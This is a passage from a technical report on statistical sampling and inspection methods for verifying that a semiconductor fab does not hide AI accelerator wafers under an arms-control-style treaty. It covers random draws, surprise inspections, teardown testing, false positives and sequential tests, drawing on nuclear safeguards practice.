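All these calculations treat the measurement errors as known, but inspectors have to estimate them from earlier pairs of operator and inspector measurements. Burr and colleagues tested the effect of this by simulating at least 100,000 sets of such measurements. In one example, inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a shift of 8 kilograms of plutonium among 200 items, with a 5 percent false alarm probability. The correct sample size is 22 items. When inspectors estimated the errors from only four earlier pairs, two from each of two inspections, the sample size they calculated was typically off by about 13 items. With 500 pairs, it was still off by about 6.

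According to the paper, four pairs are too few, and 30 to 50 pairs, collected over three to five inspections, are feasible with reasonable resources. Taking more pairs from one inspection cannot replace more inspections, because the systematic error may change between visits and a single visit shows only one value of it. A new fab inspectorate would have no pairs from earlier inspections, so it should run trial counts over several separate periods before the treaty relies on D, and start with a larger sample than the formula gives.

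If errors grow with the amount measured, variation between items also adds to the uncertainty of D, even though inspectors compare each item with its own record. In an example from Burr and colleagues, a 50 percent variation in the items' contents raises the standard deviation of D by 15 percent. Yields at the illustrative fab vary by only 20 percent, so the effect there would be smaller.

### Combining the two tests

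Inspectors need both item-by-item tests and D because the operator can choose between large and small falsifications. Burr and colleagues compared the two in a simulated stock of 200 items, of which inspectors measured 30. When the operator falsified 20 items, the item tests and D each had a 17 percent chance of detecting it. When the operator falsified 40, the chance fell to 6 percent for the item tests and 14 percent for D. These chances are low because the example assumes large measurement errors.

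The IAEA's sampling plans have assumed item-by-item tests. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, analyse plans that also apply a D test to each stratum, because D is better at detecting bias defects. They ask whether inspectors could then take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* also considers using D alone. Using D alone would be a mistake at a fab, because an operator could write off 250 whole wafers and inspectors would need a large sample to draw even one of them.

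The illustrative fab would not need to give up any more wafers for the second test. At the usual sampling fraction of 1.19 percent, the sample taken at the gate already includes about 238 of the 20,000 accelerator wafers. Inspectors can count the good dies on these before the laboratory takes the wafers apart. If the random error is one die per wafer and the systematic error is 0.1, D would have a 96 percent chance of detecting the operator who hides a die on every second wafer, with a false alarm probability of 1 percent. An operator who hid five dies on each of 2,000 wafers would almost certainly fail the item-by-item test, because about 24 of those wafers would be in the sample.

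## Drawing the sample at random and without warning

In the earlier 30-wafer example, an operator who learned in advance which wafers inspectors would take could reduce the inspectors' chance of detection from 95 percent to zero.

Sampling in a regular pattern is almost as bad. The IAEA distinguishes random sampling, which gives every item the same chance of selection, from systematic sampling, which takes items at a fixed interval. At the illustrative fab, inspectors might take every 84th wafer on the list and choose only the starting point at random. Each wafer would still have a 1.19 percent chance of selection, but an operator who knew the interval could place the false wafers 84 positions apart. Inspectors would then draw either all of them or none, and the chance of detection would be one in 84.

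The operator also has reason to distrust the draw. Many of the wafers that the laboratory takes apart carry customers' secret designs, and an inspector could pick a wafer because a rival company had asked for it, then claim that it came up by chance. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons for using public random numbers. Auditors may bias a selection, or be accused of doing so, and the people they audit may learn the selection in advance.

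If the operator can check that the draw was random, it has no reason to suspect inspectors of targeting particular products, but the draw doesn't keep designs hidden from them. The laboratory would still receive about 143 wafers a year of a product that makes up 1 percent of the fab's output. Inspectors who also take wafers because of suspicious records need a separate, limited quota for them, since the operator can't check those choices against a random draw.

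### A draw in five steps

The two sides can make a fair draw with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Anyone with the file can compute its fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the fingerprint or find a different file with the same fingerprint. Handing over the fingerprint commits a party to the file without revealing it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes this for data centres. Inspectors would receive only hashes of the operator's confidential records, and could later demand a random selection of the records to check in a secure environment.

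At the illustrative fab, about 3,300 wafers reach the gate each day, and inspectors need 39 of them. A daily draw could work as follows:

1. The operator completes the day's list of wafers, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents by trying likely lists, and gives inspectors the hash.
2. Each side picks a secret random number and gives the other side its hash.
3. Once both sides hold these hashes, they reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
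4. A program combines the two numbers into a seed, and a published algorithm turns the seed into 39 positions on the list.
5. The operator shows inspectors the list. They check it against its hash and collect the wafers at those positions.

Anyone with the list and the two numbers can repeat the selection. Outsiders who cannot see the list can still check that the numbers match their hashes and produce the same positions.

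Suppose inspectors want three lots out of ten, numbered 0 to 9, and each side picks a six-digit number. They add the numbers one digit at a time and keep only the last digit of each sum:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's number | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Inspectors' number | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Last digit of the sum | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

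Inspectors read from the left, skip the repeated 6, and take lots 6, 7 and 3. If they chose their digits at random, each digit in the bottom row was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, whatever the operator chose. The same holds if the operator chose at random, whatever the inspectors chose, so each side needs to trust only its own number.

The hashes prevent either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's. Without them, an operator with false wafers in lot 7 could learn that the inspectors' number was 296517 and then choose 000000, so that inspectors would take lots 2, 9 and 6 and miss lot 7.

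Six-digit numbers are too short for real use, because a computer could hash all million possibilities almost instantly and find the match. Numbers of nearly 80 digits would be safe. Six digits may also yield fewer than three different lots, so a real algorithm would keep hashing the seed until it had enough digits.

### Refusals, second attempts and late changes

The side that reveals last can work out the result before the other side does. If it dislikes the result, it can withhold its number and blame a computer fault.

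Simply repeating the draw would reward this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole year's sample came from one draw and that a cheating operator has a 5 percent chance of escaping detection in it. A second attempt raises that chance to almost 10 percent, ten attempts raise it to 40 percent, and 60 raise it to 95 percent. Inspectors could abuse repeated draws too, since 100 attempts would give them a 70 percent chance of drawing any particular wafer they wanted.

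The treaty should therefore allow one draw per list, at a fixed time. If one side fails to reveal its number by the deadline, a public random value published later can replace it. The side that refused still gets a second chance this way, so refusal needs a penalty. If the operator refuses, inspectors could double the sample, which would limit the operator's overall chance of escape to 5.2 percent. If the inspectors refuse, they should have to explain why to the treaty's governing body, and an inspector who refuses twice could lose the post.

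An operator who could edit the list after learning the seed could move the false wafers to positions the algorithm had not chosen. The hash exposes such edits, but honest fabs also need to correct their lists when engineers split a lot or scrap a wafer. The operator should add each correction as a new, time-stamped entry and leave the old entry in place. A lot that reaches the gate after the operator has committed to the day's list goes on the next day's list. If a wafer disappears from the list after the draw, inspectors should treat it as missing.

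### Dice, beacons and verifiable functions

Election officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed, which determines which ballots they audit. Everyone in the room can follow this without knowing any cryptography. At a fab, the two sides would have to roll again for every list, because an operator who knew the seed could work out the positions in later draws. Rolling would take only a few minutes a day at the gate, but distant governments would have to rely on witnesses and video to rule out loaded dice.

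A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. NIST describes a beacon that might publish 512 random bits every minute, mixed from at least two generators. The beacon signs and time-stamps each value and links it to earlier ones by hashes, so nobody can change an old value without being detected. NIST lists sampling lots for quality measurement as a possible use. However, whoever runs a beacon could see a value before publishing it, and a Chinese fab is unlikely to trust an American agency with that advantage. NIST's format lets users securely combine several beacons, so rival governments could each contribute one.

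*Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, describes a beacon that generates random bits from quantum measurements and certifies that they are very close to perfectly random. Inspectors and fab operators would still have to agree on whom to trust to run the beacon and check its certificates.

The drand beacon, run by the League of Entropy, divides the trust among many organisations. Each holds part of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. A smaller group cannot predict or change the value. Members cannot steer the result by withholding their contributions, because any large enough group produces the same value.

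With a verifiable random function, one party holds a secret key that turns any input, such as a wafer number, into a random-looking output and a proof. Nobody else can predict the output, but anyone can use the proof to check it against a public key. Inspectors could keep their selection secret until they collected the wafers, then prove that they had followed the selection rule. But they would know the selection early and could leak it. They would also have to fix the key before seeing the wafer numbers, because otherwise they could try many keys until one selected the wafers they wanted.

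For the daily draw at the gate, an exchange of secret numbers works best because neither side has to trust an outsider. If one side refuses, drand could supply the replacement value. A verifiable random function is better suited to surprise checks on the fab floor, where inspectors want to choose storage positions without warning the operator.

### Declarations in a sealed mailbox

Nuclear inspectors cannot stay at every plant, so they have to prevent operators from preparing for their visits. An operator that knows the date can keep honest records only for that week. If inspectors come unannounced, the operator can still correct false records while the inspectors wait at the gate, unless it has already filed those records somewhere it cannot change them.

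In 1984, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed a solution called the mailbox. The operator regularly files declarations that it cannot alter, before it knows whether inspectors will come, and keeps each item on site for an agreed holding time. Inspectors arrive on random dates and compare a sample of the items with the declarations. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions for extending the results to items that inspectors never saw. Every item must be available for selection at some point, the operator must declare each item's contents before learning which items inspectors will check, and the operator must not alter an item after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

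An earlier trial at a General Electric fuel plant in 1989 and 1990 did not meet these conditions. According to Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, inspectors gave two hours' notice but had no mailbox, and the IAEA could not reach its goal of covering all the material that entered and left the plant.

The fuller test took place in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that made reactor fuel. The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminium box, with its keyboard locked inside. Staff could only switch it on and insert a diskette with the latest declarations. They also faxed the data to Vienna. Over six months, the computer recorded about 2,700 events involving some 1,000 fuel assemblies. Staff declared about 80 percent of the later assemblies one day after production and another 15 percent after three days, usually because of a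 weekend.

Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times between March and August. On each visit they unsealed the computer, copied the declarations and used software to list the items that should still be on site. The plant held about 160 assemblies on an average visit, of which about 24 were still within the planned holding time. Inspectors measured around five of these, three with a simple gamma-ray check and two with a more precise neutron instrument. They needed about three hours after arrival to identify the assemblies to measure.

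The plant could not always keep to the holding time, which was seven days at first and later four. About 20 percent of the assemblies went to packing within four days of production. If the visits were random, an assembly that stayed for four days had about a one in six chance of being there during a visit. Inspectors measured five of the 24 available assemblies, so the overall chance of catching a single false one was roughly 3 percent. The evidence supports only what Fishbone and colleagues concluded, that the mailbox and the surprise visits were practical at a large plant.

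The eight visits lasted two or three days each, for a total of 16 to 24 days on site. Fishbone and colleagues do not give the cost in money. The plant also had to make daily entries, escort the inspectors and spend an average of 75 minutes per visit producing stock lists. A Swedish trial in 1995 and 1996 concluded that surprise inspections were cost-effective, and the operator liked them. But Sanborn and Lu note that the inspectors there lacked the resources for an adequate chance of detecting false items, so the cost was low partly because they tested too little.

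The IAEA used the mailbox again in 1997 and 1998 at a plant in Ohio that was diluting weapon-usable uranium. Aronson and Gordon (2000) describe in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* how operators entered each connection or disconnection of a uranium cylinder soon after it happened. They filed corrections as separate entries that gave the date and time of the mistake. Inspectors could also compare the declarations with video and with automatic scales under the cylinders, so a false entry had to agree with two other records to go unnoticed. Kumakura reports in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that fuel plants in Japan have adopted the mailbox and random inspections for regular use.

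### How quickly inspectors get in

Even a surprise inspection gives the operator some warning, because inspectors have to pass through security before they reach the material. Switzerland allows two hours for this. In the German text of droit-bilingue.ch's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021), the two hours start when the inspection is announced, but in the English translation they start when the inspectors arrive. The difference matters if inspectors telephone from the airport, so a fab treaty should specify when the time limit starts.

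Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, have had a similar rule since the 1980s. Their operators agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, according to *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006).

| Type of inspection | Notice or time to access | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, most low-enriched uranium | One week | IAEA |
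| Routine, plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 24 hours | IAEA |
| Extra access during an inspection already under way | Two hours, exceptionally less | IAEA |
| Unannounced, Switzerland | Two hours | droit-bilingue.ch |
| Unannounced, centrifuge halls | Two hours | Boyer and colleagues |
| Ohio plant, 1997–98 | About one hour, up to three outside working hours | Aronson and Gordon |
| Swedish trial, 1995–96 | 30 minutes | Sanborn and Lu |

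A two-hour gap is too long for a fab, where an overhead track can move a lot across the building in minutes. Boyer and colleagues suggest covering the gap at centrifuge plants with cameras that inspectors switch on when they announce a visit. Fab inspectors could do the same and also copy the track's log on arrival to see which lots moved in the meantime.

### Long processing times and cleanrooms

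Inspectors who are not always on site need the operator to hold finished goods for them, and they have to come more often if the holding time is short. For a centrifuge plant with a 50 percent detection goal, Boyer and colleagues calculated that six inspections a year would be enough if the operator held each cylinder for 32 days, and 18 if it held each one for 11 days. At the illustrative fab, 11 days of output is about 36,000 wafers. Few customers would accept that delay, so it makes more sense to station inspectors at the gate and hold each lot for only a few hours. Surprise visits are still useful for finding unlisted wafers on the floor.

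Surprise visits to the floor are easier because a wafer spends three months in production. If visits are never more than three months apart, every wafer will be there for at least one. The long production time also makes substitution hard, because an operator who learns that inspectors have chosen a false lot cannot make a true one in two hours. The operator would need to have a true lot ready under the same wafer numbers, and inspectors looking for duplicates might find it.

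With a mailbox, the operator could declare each lot's product when processing starts, about three months before the draw. If a declaration was false, the operator would have to leave it uncorrected or file a correction that inspectors could see. Honest operators also relabel lots when orders change, but a correction shortly before shipment would deserve a closer look.

Cleanrooms slow inspectors down. People shed particles that ruin chips, so everyone who enters has to change into a protective suit, and staff open wafer carriers only in filtered air. Inspectors can save time by keeping suits, cameras and number readers in a sealed cabinet on site. At the gate, they can watch the fab's own equipment lift the chosen wafer out of its carrier. On the floor, if a chosen lot is inside a machine and stopping the machine would damage the lot, inspectors should keep the machine in view until the lot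 comes out.

The operator will also want to hide its recipes and machine settings. Under what the IAEA calls managed access, a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do their work. For example, a fab could cover its screens but would have to leave the numbers on its wafers visible.

### When a chosen wafer is missing or broken

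An operator may try to destroy false wafers that are drawn for inspection. On average, about three of the 250 false wafers will be among the 14,294 that inspectors choose in a year. If the operator could get rid of a chosen wafer and inspectors excused one loss a year, its chance of escaping detection would rise from 5 to 20 percent. With two excused losses it would be 43 percent, and with three 65 percent. Drawing a replacement at random from the rest of the list would barely help inspectors, because the replacement would almost certainly be a true wafer.

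Inspectors can prevent most such losses by taking custody of the carriers before the two sides reveal their numbers. The operator then cannot touch a wafer between the draw and its collection. The Westinghouse inspectors similarly put temporary seals on the items they had chosen.

If one chosen wafer in 10,000 breaks accidentally during handling, the illustrative fab will break one or two a year. A broken wafer is still good evidence, because one complete die normally shows what the wafer was. The operator should have to hand over all the pieces, including the one with the engraved number, so that inspectors can check that they fit together and weigh as much as a whole wafer.

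A wafer that vanishes without leaving any pieces is much more suspicious, and inspectors should treat it as false until the operator accounts for it. They should also test other wafers from its lot, although clean results would not clear the missing wafer, because it may have been the only false one.

Some wafers will only appear to be missing. Fishbone and colleagues found mismatches between the mailbox, the plant's stock lists and the items on the floor. The causes included data errors, software limits, items that inspectors could not reach and material that moved during the count. Inspectors investigated the mismatches by checking original documents and questioning staff. Cankaya warns that a cheat has less to fear if he can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, and that inspectors who treat every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. He wants both sides to agree beforehand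 on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. For a missing wafer, the steps could be a search within hours, then a review of the track and machine logs, and finally an inspection of every place the wafer could have gone.

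## Testing in stages when analysis destroys the sample

After inspectors collect their 14,294 wafers, a laboratory has to identify them, and the most conclusive tests require taking a chip apart. Technicians strip away material and photograph the exposed circuit with a scanning electron microscope, which can show single transistors but works slowly. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed an area of at most about 2 square millimetres on each of four chips, which took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. Photographing slightly less than 1 square millimetre of the most advanced chip, made on a 28-nanometre process, took 36 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would need about three and a half years to cover an H100's die.

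Inspectors only have to tell an accelerator from a phone processor, so a small patch of each wafer may be enough. But at 36 hours per patch, 14,294 wafers a year would still need 59 microscopes running day and night. Newer chips are also harder to analyse. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 publications on reverse engineering and found that the equipment costs millions of dollars. Most published work on taking chips apart covers processes of 28 nanometres or older, and only four publications deal with the transistor type that chipmakers introduced around 2012. Government and industry laboratories may be well ahead of this public research. Karadağ and colleagues add that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because mistakes in preparing one can be irreversible. This matters less for inspectors, because a wafer carries dozens of copies.

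### A quick check before the teardown

Inspectors can avoid destroying most wafers by first examining them with a method that does no damage. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap one. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths just above 1,000 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect this light. Light shone through the back of a chip reflects off the lowest metal layers and forms a picture of the circuit. The picture resolves details of one or two micrometres, which is too coarse to show single logic gates but fine enough to count and measure memory blocks and other large units. A view from the front is less useful because a grid of power wiring often hides the logic.

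An accelerator's many identical processor blocks should look quite different from the varied layout of a phone processor. However, Huang photographed finished chips, so an inspectorate would have to show that the method works through a full-thickness wafer. The inspectorate would also need a reference picture of every declared product.

In a two-phase plan, inspectors give n wafers the quick check. The laboratory then takes apart every suspect wafer, plus a random share r of the wafers that passed. Let q₁ be the chance that the quick check recognises a false wafer, and q₂ the same chance for the teardown. Inspectors catch a false wafer if they select it, if it then reaches the laboratory as a suspect or through the random draw, and if the teardown recognises it. With d false wafers on a list of N, the chance of missing them all is

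P(miss) ≈ (1 − (n/N) × [q₁ + (1 − q₁)r] × q₂)^d

Suppose the quick check recognises 80 percent of false wafers and wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones, and the teardown makes no errors. Inspectors at the example fab would run the quick check on 17,868 wafers and wrongly flag about 179 true ones. The table shows how the plan performs with different numbers of random teardowns, first when the quick check works as expected and then when the operator has found a disguise that always defeats it.

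| Passed wafers taken apart | All wafers taken apart | Detection if the quick check works | Detection if a disguise defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | 95% | 0% |
| 350 | 529 | 95% | 7% |
| 3,323 | 3,502 | 96% | 50% |
| 11,002 | 11,181 | 97% | 90% |

Random teardowns add almost nothing if the quick check works. They guard against false wafers disguised to pass it, so the right number depends on how likely such a disguise is. About 3,300 teardowns seems a reasonable compromise, because the operator would lose only a quarter as many wafers as under the original plan, and inspectors would still have a 50 percent chance of detecting a perfect disguise. Inspectors have to keep every checked wafer in custody until they have drawn the random sample, or the operator could replace a false wafer that had passed with a genuine one.

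Nuclear inspectors also combine quick and exact instruments. Jaech's *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode* refers to separate IAEA sample-size formulas for each kind.

### When a true wafer tests positive

A false positive is a test result that wrongly identifies a true wafer as false. If the illustrative fab hid 250 false wafers, the quick check would flag about three of them along with the 179 true ones, so only about one in 60 flagged wafers would be false. Inspectors should therefore treat a flagged wafer as a candidate for teardown, not as grounds for an accusation.

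Teardowns produce false positives too. Puschner's team compared their photographs with design files that a colleague had altered in 40 places among 3.4 million cells (the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic). They found 37 of the 40 differences but also flagged 517 unaltered cells, some because of dust or debris. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) suggests that working in a cleanroom would improve the results.

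Each of the four chips had at least six wrongly flagged cells, so a laboratory that failed a wafer over one differing cell would fail every correctly declared wafer. The laboratory could instead ignore differences in up to 1 percent of cells, about 33 times the highest error rate in the experiment, and still detect an accelerator declared as a phone processor, which would differ almost everywhere.

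A sampling plan has to allow for the false positives that remain. Suppose inspectors receive a tip that all 250 false wafers are in one product run of 12,500, or 2 percent of the run. Their test recognises every false wafer but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of true ones. The parties want at most a 5 percent chance of missing the false wafers and at most a 5 percent chance of flagging a run that has none.

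If inspectors allow no positives, they need a sample of 149, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. But an honest run would then produce at least one positive with probability 1 − 0.999^149, or 14 percent, which is far above the limit. If they allow one positive, the chance of a miss is the chance of drawing no false wafers or exactly one:

0.98^n + n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest sample that satisfies this is 236, and the chance of flagging an honest run falls to 2.4 percent. These figures ignore false positives in the cheating run, which would raise its share of positives from 2 to 2.1 percent and make a miss slightly less likely.

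Allowing one positive means tolerating one unexplained test result, but a confirmed false wafer still fails the inspection under a zero-acceptance plan.

This method would not work for the whole fab, where only 0.02 percent of wafers are false. Cheating would raise the share of positives from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and inspectors would need roughly 275,000 tests to distinguish the two rates with the same error risks, so they have to investigate each positive instead. With 3,502 teardowns, they could expect three or four false positives a year.

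### Stopping early

Inspectors can save tests on the suspicious run by using double sampling. They test a first sample and accept the run if it has few positives, reject it if it has many, and test a second sample only if the number falls in between. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares this with testing a single sample of 134 items from a delivery of 1,000 and accepting the delivery if at most three are bad. The double sampling plan uses up to two samples of 88 each. The customer accepts the delivery if the first sample has at most one bad item and rejects it if there are four or more. Otherwise, the customer tests the second sample and accepts the delivery if the two samples have at most four bad items in total. The risks are almost the same, but if 1 percent of the delivery is bad, the average number of tests falls from 134 to about 106.

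For the suspicious run, inspectors could test 160 wafers first, clear the run if none is positive, and flag it if two or more are. If exactly one is positive, they would test another 124 and clear the run only if all 124 are negative. An honest run would need 177 tests on average instead of 236.

Inspectors can also reconsider after every test. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, and published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be at a cheating fab to how probable they would be at an honest one. In the example, the ratio starts at 1 and changes with every result:

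- A positive multiplies it by 0.02/0.001, or 20.
- A negative multiplies it by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.981.

With both error risks at 5 percent, inspectors flag the run when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and clear it when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If the ratio is between these limits, they test another wafer. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* states the same rule with logarithms, so each result adds to a total instead of multiplying a ratio.

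A run with no positives is cleared after 154 tests, because 0.98098 to the 154th power is just below 1/19. One positive cancels the effect of about 156 negatives, so a run with a single positive normally needs 311 tests to be cleared. A second positive by the 160th test would flag the run. A single positive among the first three tests would also flag it. This is harsh on the operator, but an honest operator has only a 0.3 percent chance of it happening in a given run.

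| Plan | Average tests for an honest run | Chance of flagging an honest run | Chance of missing 2 percent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No positives allowed | 149 | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| One positive allowed | 236 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Double sampling, 160 + 124 | 177 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Sequential test | 176 | 1.6% | 5.1% |

The sequential test slightly exceeds the 5 percent limit because Wald's stopping limits are approximations. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average, whether the fab is honest or cheating. In this example, though, sequential testing saves only one observation compared with double sampling.

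When a laboratory takes eight weeks to report, double sampling is much more practical than waiting for each result before starting the next test, which would stretch 154 tests over almost 24 years. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that even double sampling is very difficult or impossible when tests are slow or take place off site. Inspectors can reduce the delay by collecting all 284 wafers at once and keeping the last 124 under seal. If the first sample is enough to reach a decision, they return the sealed wafers undamaged.

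BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* allows sequential plans for a single large batch if the expected share of bad items is well below 10 percent. The standard assumes that bad items occur randomly and independently, but drawing wafers at random serves the same purpose.

### When stopping early saves nothing

If the test makes no errors and one false wafer fails the inspection, inspectors always have to test the full sample at an honest fab, because no wafer tests positive and each negative is only weak evidence that the fab is honest. In the example, each negative would multiply the ratio by 0.98, and inspectors would need 149 negatives to bring the chance of a miss below 5 percent, the same number as with a fixed sample. They would save tests only at a cheating fab, where they could stop at the first false wafer, after about 48 tests on average. For the illustrative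 fab's yearly sample, a reliable test with careful confirmation comes close to this case, so a treaty's budget should cover the whole sample.

The parties have to agree on the stopping rule before the first test, because otherwise either side could use the results so far to choose when to stop. Inspectors who distrusted an operator could keep testing until they got a positive. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, they would have a 63 percent chance of getting one from an honest fab within 1,000 tests and a 95 percent chance within 2,995. An operator could argue for stopping while every result was still negative. If inspectors agreed to stop after 50 negatives, they would miss a false share of 2 percent 36 percent of the time.

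A properly designed sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the data. Wald showed that at an honest fab the likelihood ratio has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long testing continues. This guarantee holds only if inspectors calculate the ratio from every result and keep its assumptions fixed, so they can't drop an inconvenient result or switch from a 2 percent target to a 1 percent target halfway through.

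### Tests that finish too late

Testing in stages takes time, which the operator can use to package and ship the chips. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, modelled routine inspections of sites that store many identical items. The IAEA uses the term item facility for a site, such as a reactor fuel store, where all material stays in separate, intact units. In the game, inspectors have to detect a violation within a critical time. Canty and colleagues derived equilibrium strategies for inspections and discussed what it takes to deter a violation.

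Avenhaus and Krieger work through a related game that the same three researchers published in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001). Its smallest version has two periods, each as long as the critical time, and inspectors can make one inspection, at the end of either period. The operator can cheat at the start of either period or stay honest. An inspection after the first period is too early to catch cheating in the second, and one after the second is too late to catch cheating in the first.

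If there are no false alarms, inspectors can toss a coin to choose the date. Let G again be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss from being caught, F the cost of a false alarm and α its probability. If β is the chance that a timely inspection misses the violation, the operator stays honest when

G < (A − αF)² / (2A − αF), where A = (G + L)(1 − β)

With a perfect test and no false alarms, this reduces to G < L. For example, a loss 20 percent greater than the gain is enough to deter cheating. But if inspections raise false alarms 40 percent of the time, and each false alarm does the operator harm equal to half of G, the same loss is no longer enough.

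At a fab, the critical time is the roughly ten weeks between finishing a wafer and shipping the accelerator. Two eight-week laboratory rounds would miss that deadline. The game treats late detection as no better than none. That assumption is too strict for chips that remain useful for years, but it is a good reason to do the quick check at the gate. Inspectors can then hold a suspect wafer's lot while the laboratory works. Double sampling would require the laboratory to finish each round in about five weeks, or the operator to hold the whole run.

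### From a positive result to a finding

Avenhaus and Krieger assume that inspectors can always clear up a false alarm. In practice, inspectors need a procedure for doing this, and the treaty should set it out in advance with a deadline for each step.

Inspectors should start with a retest, in which a second team takes apart another die from the same wafer. That die should be mixed in with dies from known true wafers so the team doesn't know which is suspect. If the two tests are independent and each wrongly fails one true wafer in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in a year with 14,294 teardowns would be 1.4 percent. Requiring a wafer to fail both tests also makes it easier for a false wafer to escape. If each test detects 95 percent of false wafers, about 90 percent will fail both, and inspectors need about 5 percent more wafers to compensate.

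Retesting exposes errors caused by accidents such as dust, but not a mistake in the reference picture. For example, Huang mentions silent die revisions, in which a manufacturer changes a chip without announcing it. Every die on the wafer would then differ from the outdated reference, and every retest would produce the same wrong result.

The operator also needs evidence that the inspectors' laboratory has not handled. Before the first teardown, technicians should cut the wafer in two and store one half under both parties' seals. If the operator disputes the result, a third laboratory that both parties accept can test dies from the sealed half.

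The operator should then have a fixed time to explain the result. If the operator says a customer revised the design, inspectors can ask for the new mask files and compare them with the wafer. If it says staff relabelled the lot, its records should show a correction time-stamped before the draw. Inspectors should not clear the wafer based on an explanation they cannot check.

If the wafer is confirmed as false, the operator has failed the inspection, but inspectors still don't know how much the operator has hidden. Finding one false wafer in a random sample of 14,294 is consistent with anywhere from about 4 to 400 false wafers on the list. Inspectors should first examine the other 24 wafers in the same lot, then sample more widely from lots with the same declared product or masks. They can use the quick check for most of this work because they now have a picture of the hidden chip. If they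 find no more false wafers, that limits how large the violation is likely to be, but the operator has still failed the inspection.

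## Adding up detection over repeated inspections

The 95 percent chance of detection at the illustrative fab applies to a whole year of sampling. If the operator spreads the 250 false wafers evenly over the year, about 21 reach the gate each month. With a sampling fraction of 1.19 percent, inspectors have a 22 percent chance of drawing at least one that month.

Let p be the chance of detection in one inspection. If the inspections are independent, the operator escapes all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the cumulative chance of detection is

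P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At 22 percent a month, this gives 53 percent after three months, 78 percent after six and 95 percent after twelve.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of how companies handle data. An auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficient one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three yearly audits. The book concludes that the frequency of audits matters less than the detection rate within each one. Its example only weakly supports this, since perfect recognition would raise the 69 percent to 78 and a fourth yearly audit would raise it to 79. Perfect recognition would, however, take one year less.

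### When repetition stops helping

Inspections are not independent if they all share the same weakness. With the 20 percent chance of a perfect disguise from the earlier example, and a test that is otherwise perfect, inspectors have a 76 percent chance of detection in the first year. If they treated each year as independent, they would calculate a 99.9 percent chance over five years. The actual chance is 80 percent, because a disguise that works in the first year also works in later years.

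Inspectors can reduce this problem by changing their methods from time to time. When a better method becomes available, they can also use it to retest the old half-wafers they keep under seal in case of disputes. A disguise would then have to withstand future tests as well as current ones.

The formula also assumes that the operator keeps cheating. A false wafer passes the gate only once, so an operator who makes 21 of them in March, enough for more than 800 accelerators, and then stops has a 78 percent chance of never being caught. Later inspections would give another chance of detection only if the false items stayed where inspectors could find them, as in a store of nuclear material.

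### A steady trickle or a sudden burst

The chance of detection at the gate depends on how many false wafers have passed, regardless of how long they took. An operator who sends out all 250 in one week faces the same 95 percent risk of detection as one who spreads them over a year. However, the pace affects how many accelerators exist by the time inspectors know. The table assumes that the laboratory takes eight weeks to identify a wafer.

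| Time since the first false wafer | Steady: accelerators produced | Steady: chance of a finding | Burst: accelerators produced | Burst: chance of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 1,540 | 0% | 10,000 | 0% |
| 13 weeks | 2,500 | 25% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 26 weeks | 5,000 | 65% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 52 weeks | 10,000 | 92% | 10,000 | 95% |

A steady programme would produce about 3,360 accelerators on average before inspectors drew a false wafer, and it could produce another 1,540 while the laboratory examined the wafer. Inspectors would usually learn of a burst sooner, but they would have only a week or two to stop the chips before they left packaging.

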